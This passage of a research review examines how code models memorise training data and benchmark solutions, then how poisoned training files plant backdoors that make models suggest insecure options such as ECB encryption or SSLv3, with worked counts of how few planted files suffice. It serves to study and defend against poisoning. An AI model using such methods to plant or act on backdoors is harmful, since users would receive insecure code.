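If a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, its sensitivity is 0.5, the drop from the third score to the fourth. A model that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in five equal steps has a sensitivity of 0.14. Both lose the same amount overall, but the first loses most of it in one step, which is the pattern expected of memorised answers.

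On the benchmarks for writing code, most models scored below 0.4. StarCoder2, a successor to the StarCoder model that Meeus and colleagues tested, reached about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. That was far above the other models' scores and its own results on similar benchmarks. The high score fits its developers' disclosure that they included APPS in its training data. They also included CodeContests, another of the benchmarks, but StarCoder2 did not stand out there, so the test missed that exposure.

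A model that never saw the original problem may still show high sensitivity because it knows too little about the subject to cope with an unfamiliar version. Djiré and colleagues call this a knowledge gap, and their formula cannot distinguish it from memorisation. All the models were more sensitive when writing tests, at roughly 0.4 to 0.7, and the results were similar on all three benchmarks for that task. Memorisation would explain this only if every model had memorised every benchmark, so it is more likely that writing tests is simply harder.

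The changes may also make the code harder for people to understand, although the researchers intended to make only changes that a human would ignore. Programmers choose names that explain what the code does. If `weight` and `zone` in a pricing function became random strings, a person would also find the function harder to repair.

Low sensitivity scores are also hard to interpret. Researchers have long suspected that models were trained on Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs from real Java projects, and on CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws. Yet sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks, and it stayed below 0.1 on CVEFixes for every model. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may have learned general patterns from such bugs.

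They also offer a less reassuring explanation: if the training data contains many slightly different versions of a problem, the model may learn to tolerate small changes while still relying on memory. Heavy duplication would then *lower* the sensitivity score. Renaming variables may also be too mild a change to disrupt some memorised answers. And because the formula measures only drops in performance, a model that does badly on the original problem will have low sensitivity whatever the reason.

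The perturbation test is therefore useful mainly for finding suspicious cases to investigate, such as StarCoder2 on APPS. A low score does not rule out contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in the training data.

### Comparing with known solutions

When a task already has a public solution, researchers can check how much of it appears in the model's answer. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this for whole software projects in *E2E-SWE*. In each of their 186 tasks, a coding agent starts with an empty folder and must build a working program from a written specification. The tasks are based on real GitHub projects with a median of about 7,400 lines of code. The agent has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original.

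The researchers cut the agent's code and the original into overlapping stretches of 12 tokens. If $G_{12}$ is the collection of stretches in the generated code and $R_{12}$ the collection in the original, the overlap, which they call containment, is

$$\frac{|G_{12}\cap R_{12}|}{|G_{12}|}$$

An overlap of 60% means that 60% of the stretches the agent wrote also occur in the original project.

Of the 13 models, five had at least one task with an overlap above 50%:

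| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Success rate on tasks above 50%, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 | 9.6 points higher |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 | 5.3 points higher |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
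| Eight other models | 11–33% | 0 | 0 | – |

Twelve tokens is only a line or two of code, and programmers working from the same specification will write some identical lines. The study has no control model known not to have seen the projects, but the other models are a rough substitute, since all 13 worked from the same specifications and eight never exceeded 33% overlap on any task. Shared conventions therefore cannot explain overlaps of more than 90%, and in those cases the model was almost certainly reproducing the original from memory.

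A low overlap is weaker evidence. The three GPT models in the study never scored above 23%, but a model that rewrites what it has memorised, as OLMo-3 did with the commission rates, would also score low.

Memorisation helped the models surprisingly little. Claude Fable 5 did slightly worse on the 30 tasks with high overlap than on the others. The largest benefit, 9.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, amounts to two or three extra successes in 25 tasks and could easily be due to chance.

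One reason is that the marking was strict. Engineers wrote new tests for each task instead of reusing the project's own, and a program had to pass all of them, so a single missing feature meant failure even if the rest of the code closely matched the original. Another reason is that the overlap formula divides by the amount of code the model wrote, not by the size of the original, and the models usually wrote much less than the original contained. An overlap of 98% means that nearly everything the model wrote was in the original, but half the original could still be missing.

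### When the tests reward recall

Memory can help a model far more when a benchmark's tests are flawed. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 and that became a standard measure of how well AI systems program. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests.

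OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had become suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that such an option had been added around version 4.1 of the project. This detail came from its training data, and the model used it while solving the task in the ordinary way.

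OpenAI then systematically tested three models for contamination: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For every problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal details it could have learned only from training. GPT-5 had the real solution and might have leaked it, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

All three models reproduced the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the description and the exact code change, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix had removed.

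OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the results show that contamination exists but not how widespread it is. The prompts were designed to bring out memorised text, which a normal request might not do. Still, reciting a fix from an identifier alone is much clearer evidence of recall than solving the problem correctly, because an identifier contains nothing to reason from. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high.

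Unlike Ding and colleagues, OpenAI found signs that recall improved the models' results. The tests probably explain the difference. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features missing from the description. A model that has seen the original fix knows the name or feature the tests require, while one working from the description has to guess. Ding and colleagues made sure their specifications covered everything the tests checked, which removes most of that advantage.

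OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix. It has since withdrawn that advice and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too, mostly because of faulty tests and unclear or misleading instructions.

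## Why are some snippets memorised and others not?

For each token in a training document, the training software measures a loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L=-\log P(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. At a temperature of 1, the push on the right token's score is proportional to $1-P$, where $P$ is the token's probability, so the push is strong at 10% and weak at 99%. Repeating the snippet pushes the same predictions further in the same direction. Because all documents share one set of parameters, a document that continues the same prefix differently pushes against those predictions.

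Copies therefore add up. If a dataset $D$ contains $c_i$ copies of each distinct file $x_i$, the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i c_i\,L(x_i)$$

and a file with 100 copies counts 100 times as much as a file with one. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, used this sum to explain why duplicates make a model give some samples too much weight. Going through the data several times also multiplies the exposures, as when JetBrains trained Mellum 2 on its raw code three times.

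Reproducing a snippet exactly takes much more certainty than predicting any one of its tokens, because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities at each step:

| Probability of the right token at each step | Probability of 50 right tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

These figures are for sampling at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it would return the snippet every time if the right token had a probability of 0.9 at each step. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 also raises the chance of an exact copy, from 0.5% to 54% if there is a single rival token with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

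### Repetition

Carlini and colleagues measured how repetition affects memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages and code. They grouped passages by how often each occurred in The Pile, from twice to about 900 times, and took 1,000 passages from each group. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced those 50 exactly.

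The share of passages that the model reproduced rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 20 adds about as many percentage points as going from 400 to 800. The model did reproduce some passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely.

The shape of the curve may depend on what researchers count. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) lists both this result and another in which memorisation grew faster than the number of copies. Such a steep rise could occur because the probabilities of each token multiply. Raising them from 0.9 to 0.99 makes a model more than 100 times as likely to reproduce a 50-token snippet.

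Yang and colleagues compared how often each copied code snippet occurred in CodeParrot's training data and in its outputs. The correlation was strong, at 0.80 for rank order and 0.75 for the counts themselves. The training objective should lead to such a correlation. If a licence opens 5% of the training files, a model that matched its data perfectly would start 5% of the files it wrote with that licence. The comparison covered only snippets that CodeParrot had produced, so it can't show how many common snippets the model never reproduced.

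### Why code repeats itself

Programmers often copy files, and so do their tools. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct ones, even though they had excluded forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub tracks. In *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, Máj (2023) breaks these figures down by language. Distinct files made up 60% of the Java files, 29% of the Python, 27% of the C++ and 6% of the JavaScript.

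JavaScript had so few unique files because some projects store every library they use in a folder called `node_modules`. According to a summary of the study, also titled *DéjàVu* (2017), only 6% of projects did this, but their folders held almost 70% of the files. Even without those folders, 89% of the JavaScript files were duplicates. Other copies come from frameworks such as Django, which generates the same starter files for each new project.

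Removing exact copies leaves many files that differ only in a comment or a setting. Allamanis checked ten research datasets whose creators had already removed exact copies, and found that 4.7% to 68.7% of the items were still duplicates. Many were different versions of the same file, or configuration files with different values.

Comparing individual files also finds duplicates that comparing whole repositories misses. *OpenCoder* (2024) tested both methods on 485 million Python files from GitHub. After removing duplicate repositories, the researchers could still remove about 68% of the remaining data by comparing individual files.

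Recent datasets contain just as much repetition before cleaning. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with about 6.6 billion files and removed near-duplicates to leave 3.98 billion. But their rule keeps about half the files in every group of near-duplicates, so to remove 2.7 billion files, the groups must have contained at least 5.3 billion, or 80% of the collection. A file with 1,000 near-copies would still have about 500. Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises by about the same amount with each doubling of copies, so halving the copies would reverse only one of those increases.

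Developers have also begun to train models on each project's history instead of just its latest version, which adds another kind of repetition. Chopra, who works at the code-hosting company GitLab, measured this repetition in a random sample of 306 active public repositories. The history of a typical repository contained 19 times as much code as its current version, and in a set of 25 mature projects it contained 89 times as much. An edit usually changes only a few lines, so about nine in ten tokens in a changed file were there before. Removing exact copies of files doesn't reduce this repetition, because no two versions are identical.

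A function that nobody edits is repeated exactly in every version of its file. Memorisation is tested on short passages, so this repetition could matter even when the rest of the file changes. Nobody has measured how much it adds to memorisation, and Chopra makes no claim about it. But Chopra found that the bug fixes behind SWE-bench, the benchmark from which OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified, survive in a median of 18 later versions of the files they changed. If developers trained models on those histories, the repetition could help explain why models can recite some of the fixes.

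### Copies of the text and variants of the logic

Code can also repeat in meaning while the text differs. To test whether this kind of repetition matters, Meeus and colleagues searched OLMo-3's midtraining data for near-duplicates of each function they had tested. They counted a function in the data as a textual near-duplicate if it and the tested function shared at least 40% of their five-token sequences. They counted it as a semantic near-duplicate if the two shared less than that but a separate model, which represents the meaning of code as a list of numbers, rated them as very similar.

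For the larger OLMo-3 model and Python, the average numbers were:

| What the model wrote | Textual near-duplicates of the original | Semantic near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| Different text, same behaviour | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

Functions that the model reproduced almost word for word had over 20 times as many textual near-duplicates as functions it did not reproduce. Functions whose behaviour it reproduced in different code had few textual near-duplicates but six times as many semantic ones. When the researchers put both counts into one statistical model, textual near-duplicates predicted textual reproduction and semantic near-duplicates predicted functional reproduction in all five programming languages.

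This fits the training objective. Training on identical copies rewards the model for predicting the same next token each time. Variants, such as those of the function with the Bulgarian commission rates, share only their logic, and training on them rewards different tokens.

However, these groups include every function the model reproduced, even if the control model reproduced it too. Common tasks have many variants, and any capable model can write one without having memorised it. Part of the link between semantic variants and functional reproduction may therefore come from how common the tasks are. Training models on data with different numbers of variants would show whether it does, but Meeus and colleagues did not do that.

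### Bigger models and longer prefixes

Larger models memorise more of their training data. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in GPT-Neo's size raised the share of passages it reproduced by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than small ones. The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to the whole of The Pile, GPT-Neo's training set.

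Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, extended the comparison to six families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32. Within a family, the memorisation rate again rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Larger models also memorised sequences made up of rarer tokens.

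The rate differed by a factor of up to 100 between model families. The StarCoder models had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, although none had more than 7 billion parameters. This is probably explained in large part by their training only on code. However, 32 tokens is just two or three lines and the test had no control model, so some of the 10% must be code that any good model could have predicted. OLMo-3 had a lower rate than OLMo-2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

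The length of the prefix also matters. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context, and 65% when given 450. A short prefix may occur in many documents that continue in different ways, so the model spreads its probability over several continuations. A longer prefix rules most of them out. But the StarCoder and Pythia models could often reproduce the same memorised sequence from half or fewer of the 32 prefix tokens.

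In the early Copilot trial, more context made copying rarer, but that context was mostly the developer's own code. Carlini and colleagues used long prefixes from the training data. An agent working on a copy of a public project can also receive such prefixes.

### Predictable snippets

A model needs to memorise less of a snippet if it can already predict most of it. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, of which 45 are ordinary Python that the model predicts with a probability of 0.99 each. The other five are arbitrary numbers, like the rates in the parcel function, and the model predicts each correctly with a probability of 0.1. The chance of an exact copy is about one in 157,000. If repetition raises the probability for each of those five numbers to 0.95, the chance becomes 49%, although the model has learned only five more tokens.

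*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that the code models it studied were most likely to memorise snippets that were frequent or easy to learn. They also memorised some snippets that occurred only once, though mostly in an approximate form.

Predictability only partly explains which snippets are memorised. A table of constants is much harder to guess than a loop, yet Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that CodeGen models reproduced blocks of data more often than ordinary code. All the snippets in their study came from files with several duplicates, so the models had more than one chance to learn the constants. Programmers may also be less likely to edit a table when they copy it, which would leave more identical copies in the training data.

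### Why a model learns rare cases at all

Repetition may not fully explain why models memorise. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model would be less accurate if it ignored everything it saw only once. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each example, such as the name of the object in a photograph. A classifier memorises a label, in the counterfactual sense, if it gets the example right after training on it but probably would not have done so otherwise.

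Real data has a "long tail" of many unusual cases, each rare. Suppose 10,000 obscure libraries each appear in one training file and come up in one request in 100,000. A model could ignore any one of these libraries and lose almost nothing, but if it ignored them all, it would fail on a tenth of its requests.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that an example of a rare but real category looks the same during training as a mislabelled or worthless one. A classifier has to learn both to do nearly as well as possible on future cases. This also makes poisoning hard to prevent, because a planted pattern can look like an unusual but legitimate way of writing code.

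Experiments support the idea in image classification and, beginning with *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), in some language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of unusual features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well the theory applies to more typical datasets, and that memorising errors can harm a model when the data contains many of them.

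The argument justifies only part of what code models memorise. A classifier memorises one label, whereas a model that copies a function memorises dozens of tokens in order. To use an obscure library, a model has to remember the names of its functions and the arguments they take. It doesn't need the original author's comments or copyright notice, and the Bulgarian commission rates are useless to anyone outside that business.

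Feldman's argument concerns examples that occur once, while the text that models copy most occurs hundreds of times. The argument gives a good reason for a model to learn from rare code, but it does not show that a useful model has to reproduce whole passages. The training objective is enough to explain why models do so anyway, since it rewards predicting a copyright notice accurately as much as predicting a function's arguments accurately.

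### Where the network holds memorised text

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each position separately. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes one hypothesis that the feed-forward parts store most of a model's knowledge and a competing one that the attention heads matter more.

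Researchers also disagree about which layers are involved. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews experiments that link memorised text to the lower layers, including one specific attention head. It also describes an experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced copying without harming the model's other abilities. The review concludes that a whole paragraph is not stored in any single place. The lower layers appear to encode a few influential tokens, and the model fills in the rest from its general knowledge of language, much as in the example with five arbitrary numbers.

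Chen and colleagues added random noise to the output of the models' first layer. The later layers partly corrected the noise, but less successfully for memorised text, so exact recall seems to depend on signals that are more easily disrupted. They then read off the prediction that each layer would have made if it had been the last. The probability of the next token jumped in the later layers for all text, but reached higher values for memorised tokens. Based on these results, they suggest that the early layers find the memorised content and the later ones turn it into output. This remains a hypothesis, because neither experiment shows what the early layers store.

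In a third experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time and checked how much of the memorised text changed. Within one kind of text, mostly the same heads mattered across examples. In most of the models, a few heads mattered for nearly every kind of text, and the researchers suggest that these may serve memorisation itself. But the experiment used only memorised text, so the same heads might matter just as much for text the models hadn't memorised.

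The result also does not hold for the larger code models. In the StarCoder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, no head was important in more than 90% of the domains. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap between domains was 13.6%, barely above the 11.1% expected by chance. StarCoder's important heads were also spread across its layers differently from those of any other model family, so findings from general language models may not apply to code models.

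Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how a model starts a memorised passage separately from how it continues one, in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connected components that can perform a given function. The circuits for starting a memorised passage could also continue it, but the circuits for continuing one could not start it. The model was very small, at 125 million parameters. If larger models work the same way, the first few tokens of a suggestion may largely decide whether the rest is a copy.

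## How does a planted pattern become a suggestion?

The training loss depends on how well a model predicts each next token in a document, not on who wrote the document or why, so a planted file changes the model's parameters in the same way as one written in good faith. If many files use an insecure option in a particular context, training makes the model more likely to suggest that option there, whether the files' authors were careless, out of date or malicious.

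In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell planted patterns from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. When they pasted hats onto cat pictures in an image classifier's training data, the model became more likely to predict "cat" for other pictures with a hat, even though every training label was correct. They also found triggers that nobody had planted, such as a tennis ball that could change the prediction to "tennis ball" when added to a picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. The same could happen with code. If every file in an old project uses an outdated encryption setting, a model can learn to suggest that setting there even if nobody poisoned the data.

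### A counting example

The simplest predictor is a table of counts. Suppose 1,000 training files each use either a secure or an insecure option, and 50 of them use the insecure one. Ten of the files share a project context, such as an imported in-house library, and all ten use the secure option. A poisoner then adds 40 files with the same context and the insecure option.

| Files | Insecure before | Insecure after |
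|---|---|---|
| In the project context | 0 of 10 (0%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Everywhere else | 50 of 990 (5.1%) | 50 of 990 (5.1%) |
| All files | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 90 of 1,040 (8.7%) |

Training pushes a language model towards the same shares. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the insecure option in the project context, the 50 files there add up to a loss of

$$-40\log p-10\log(1-p)$$

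This is smallest when $40/p=10/(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.8$. Decoding can then raise the insecure option's share. Sampling produces it 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 94% of the time at 0.5, while greedy decoding produces it every time.

A poisoner needs far fewer files when the context is narrow. In this example, 11 planted files would outnumber the project's ten genuine ones, but making the insecure option the most common overall would take more than 900.

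The poisoning changes the top suggestion in all of the project's files from secure to insecure, but it barely changes average accuracy. Suppose someone tests the table on another 1,000 honest files with the same mix as the originals, always taking the most common option for the context. Before the poisoning, the table is right 950 times. Afterwards it also gets the ten project files wrong, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 94%. A real benchmark tests every kind of token, and if only one prediction in 10,000 involves this option, overall accuracy drops by just 0.0001 percentage points.

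### Where a neural model departs from the counts

A table keeps each context in its own row, so the 40 planted files can affect only the rows for contexts they contain. A neural network instead turns each context into a list of numbers, and similar contexts get similar lists. A planted pattern can therefore spread to contexts that don't appear in the planted files.

A network also doesn't reproduce the shares exactly. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) counted which words follow each pair of words in a collection of simple stories. They generated training text from those counts, trained a small transformer on it, and compared the model's predictions with the true shares. Among pairs that occurred equally often, the predictions were less accurate when more words could follow. The model also gave some probability to words that never followed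 the pair.

In Zucchet and colleagues' theory, a context with *k* equally likely continuations takes up about *k* times as much of the network's capacity as a context with only one. They suggest that networks are therefore more likely to memorise sequences in which each token has a single possible continuation, though they did not test this. If they are right, a planted pattern would be easiest to learn in a context that legitimate code never continues differently.

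Adding clean data can even strengthen a planted pattern, which never happens in a table of counts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list mentioned the same first name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction in response to requests that mentioned other names or no name, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the question mentioned the original name, and always answered in English if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

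Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The poisoned lists alone leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. Training favours the smaller change to the model, which is to link German to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves only the name. The researchers describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

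$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated clean examples leave it at 3%.

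The researchers found the same effect in an image classifier, but their language models were small and only fine-tuned, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur in a full training run. Clean data isn't always necessary, since one of the models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone, which the formula cannot explain. Still, the result means that training a model only on suspicious files does not reliably show whether they are harmless. A large code collection may well supply the missing contrast, because it contains many clean files that do similar things without the trigger.

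### The first poisoned code completers

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) showed in *You Autocomplete Me* that poisoning works on code-suggestion models. They tested two systems, both trained on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One was a version of GPT-2, a transformer with over 100 million parameters. The other was Pythia, an older type of network that suggests only the name after a dot, such as a function in a library. This Pythia is unrelated to the Pythia language models that Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested.

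The researchers tried to make the models suggest an insecure option for three common choices:

- **Encryption mode.** The insecure mode, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks look identical after encryption, which reveals something about the contents.
- **Protocol version for secure connections.** The insecure version, SSLv3, has known flaws that let an attacker steal login details.
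- **Number of rounds for turning a password into an encryption key.** Too few rounds make it cheap to guess passwords. Pythia cannot suggest numbers, so this test used only GPT-2.

They planted these options in two ways. For data poisoning, they added files to the training collection and trained the model from scratch. For *model poisoning*, they took a finished model and trained it further on the planted files. Model poisoning requires access to the model, whereas anyone who publishes code can attempt data poisoning.

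The table gives the average probability of the insecure option, as a share of all the possible completions, for attacks that aimed at every user:

| Model | Choice | Before | After data poisoning | After model poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Encryption mode | 7.8% | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Protocol version | 21.4% | 60.9% | 91.5% |
| GPT-2 | Password rounds | 8.0% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Pythia | Encryption mode | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
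| Pythia | Protocol version | 0.0% | 36.9% | 87.6% |

Schuster and colleagues report that model poisoning raised the probability of the planted suggestion from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases, including attacks on individual projects. Data poisoning was weaker and less consistent, but the probabilities understate its effect, because an option becomes the top suggestion whenever it is more probable than every alternative. Data poisoning raised the probability of too few password rounds to only 24.5%, yet this became GPT-2's top suggestion in 77.4% of the test files.

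As in the counting example, overall accuracy hardly changed. The clean GPT-2 model included the name the developer had used in its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% to 92.9% for the data-poisoned versions. Accuracy dropped noticeably only in a test close to the planted pattern, which covered other names from the same security libraries. The accuracy of the top suggestion fell from 41% to 29% for the connection library and from 60% to 50% for the encryption library.

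The planted pattern also spread to projects that the attacker had not targeted, which would not have happened with a table of counts. Some attacks targeted particular repositories, which the model could recognise from features such as a distinctive import. After data poisoning, GPT-2 put the insecure encryption mode first in 49.5% of test files from the target repositories and in 22.0% of files from other projects, where it had never done so before. Pythia separated the two groups better, putting the insecure protocol first in 96.7% of the target files and 11.7% of the others.

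These were small models by today's standards, and each attack used between 800 and 6,000 planted files. The researchers created most of their test cases by inserting a relevant line into real files, and no developers took part. But newer models can learn such patterns too. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that, for one type of security weakness, a poisoned code model wrote vulnerable code for 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% without it. The original model did so for 3.4% of prompts without the trigger.

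### When is a backdoor possible at all?

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives an exact condition for a much simpler learner, which sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The learner chooses from a fixed set of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ and takes one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. One classifier in the set, $h^*$, is always right.

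The poisoner picks a "patch", a change that doesn't alter an input's true class, such as adding a harmless word to an email. They apply the patch to some spam, label it "not spam", and add it to the training data. The attack succeeds if the trained filter remains accurate on ordinary email but lets through most spam with the patch.

Whether such an attack can succeed depends on what Manoj and Blum call *memorisation capacity*. Take separate groups of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ that never occur in real data. The learner can memorise them on top of $h^*$ if, for every way of assigning a class $b_i$ to each group, the set $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

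$$\hat h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\hat h(x)=h^*(x)]=1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of real data. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of groups for which this is possible. It measures how many irrelevant facts the learner can absorb without changing any of its answers on real inputs.

A spam filter might give each of 1,000 words a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and call the message spam if the total is positive. If real messages use only 990 of the words, the other ten weights can take any value without changing any real decision. The capacity is then at least ten, and each unused word could serve as a trigger. If the real data instead fills the whole region of possible inputs, and the learner can only draw a straight boundary through it, any shift in the boundary would change some real decisions,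 so the capacity is zero.

Manoj and Blum proved two theorems about a learner's capacity to memorise something irrelevant, counting only the groups of inputs that the poisoner's patches can produce. In their setting, a successful backdoor exists if this capacity is at least one, and the number of poisoned examples it needs does not depend on the amount of clean data. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor can succeed.

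They also showed that the capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a learner's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) later found that, with unlimited computing time, the VC dimension also essentially determines whether anyone can defend a set of functions against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers.

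Language models can store irrelevant details, as the Bulgarian commission rates show, but the theorems do not apply to them directly. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and several may be reasonable, so no predictor is always right. Training also favours some equally good fits over others. This mattered in the German experiment, where the model had enough capacity to learn the backdoor but did not learn it from the poisoned lists alone.

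The theorems also assume that the trigger never occurs in real data. In the counting example, the trigger is a real project whose ten honest files contradict the 40 planted ones, so no predictor that must choose one option for that context could fit all 50. The poisoner succeeds there by outnumbering the honest files, not by exploiting spare capacity. Manoj and Blum calculated the capacity only for simple classifiers, so their result doesn't show how vulnerable a particular language model is.

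### Does the model have to memorise the planted text?

A poisoned model can suggest an insecure option without reproducing a poison document word for word. The option may be a single token, so the model needs far less certainty to suggest it than to copy a long passage. When Schuster and colleagues aimed their attacks at every user, they tested the models on files from repositories outside the training data. The models could not have been continuing memorised files, so they must have learned to associate a short string with a type of situation.

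*Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes memorising the details of an example from learning a pattern that many examples share. A planted association can involve both. The output may be a fixed string while the trigger is a broad pattern, or the other way round.

Early backdoors in language processing relied on particular rare words in the input, while some newer ones respond to its meaning, according to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). It can be hard to predict how broadly a trigger will work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested 42 different openings and found that the model had learned something narrower than the trigger's general structure. The researchers had expected it to respond to any text with that structure, because that seemed simpler to learn than an exact sequence.

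Other triggers can work without matching the planted text exactly. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during its main training run. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order, at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% of the time in exact reverse order. However, the tokens within each word had to stay in the right order.

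This backdoor makes the model switch to French and continue whatever text it has, so its output is not a fixed string either. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model's size and the language, whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger therefore seems to switch on an ability the model already had. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. That is at least plausible for insecure code, since GPT-2 already gave the insecure encryption mode a probability of 7.8% before anyone poisoned it.

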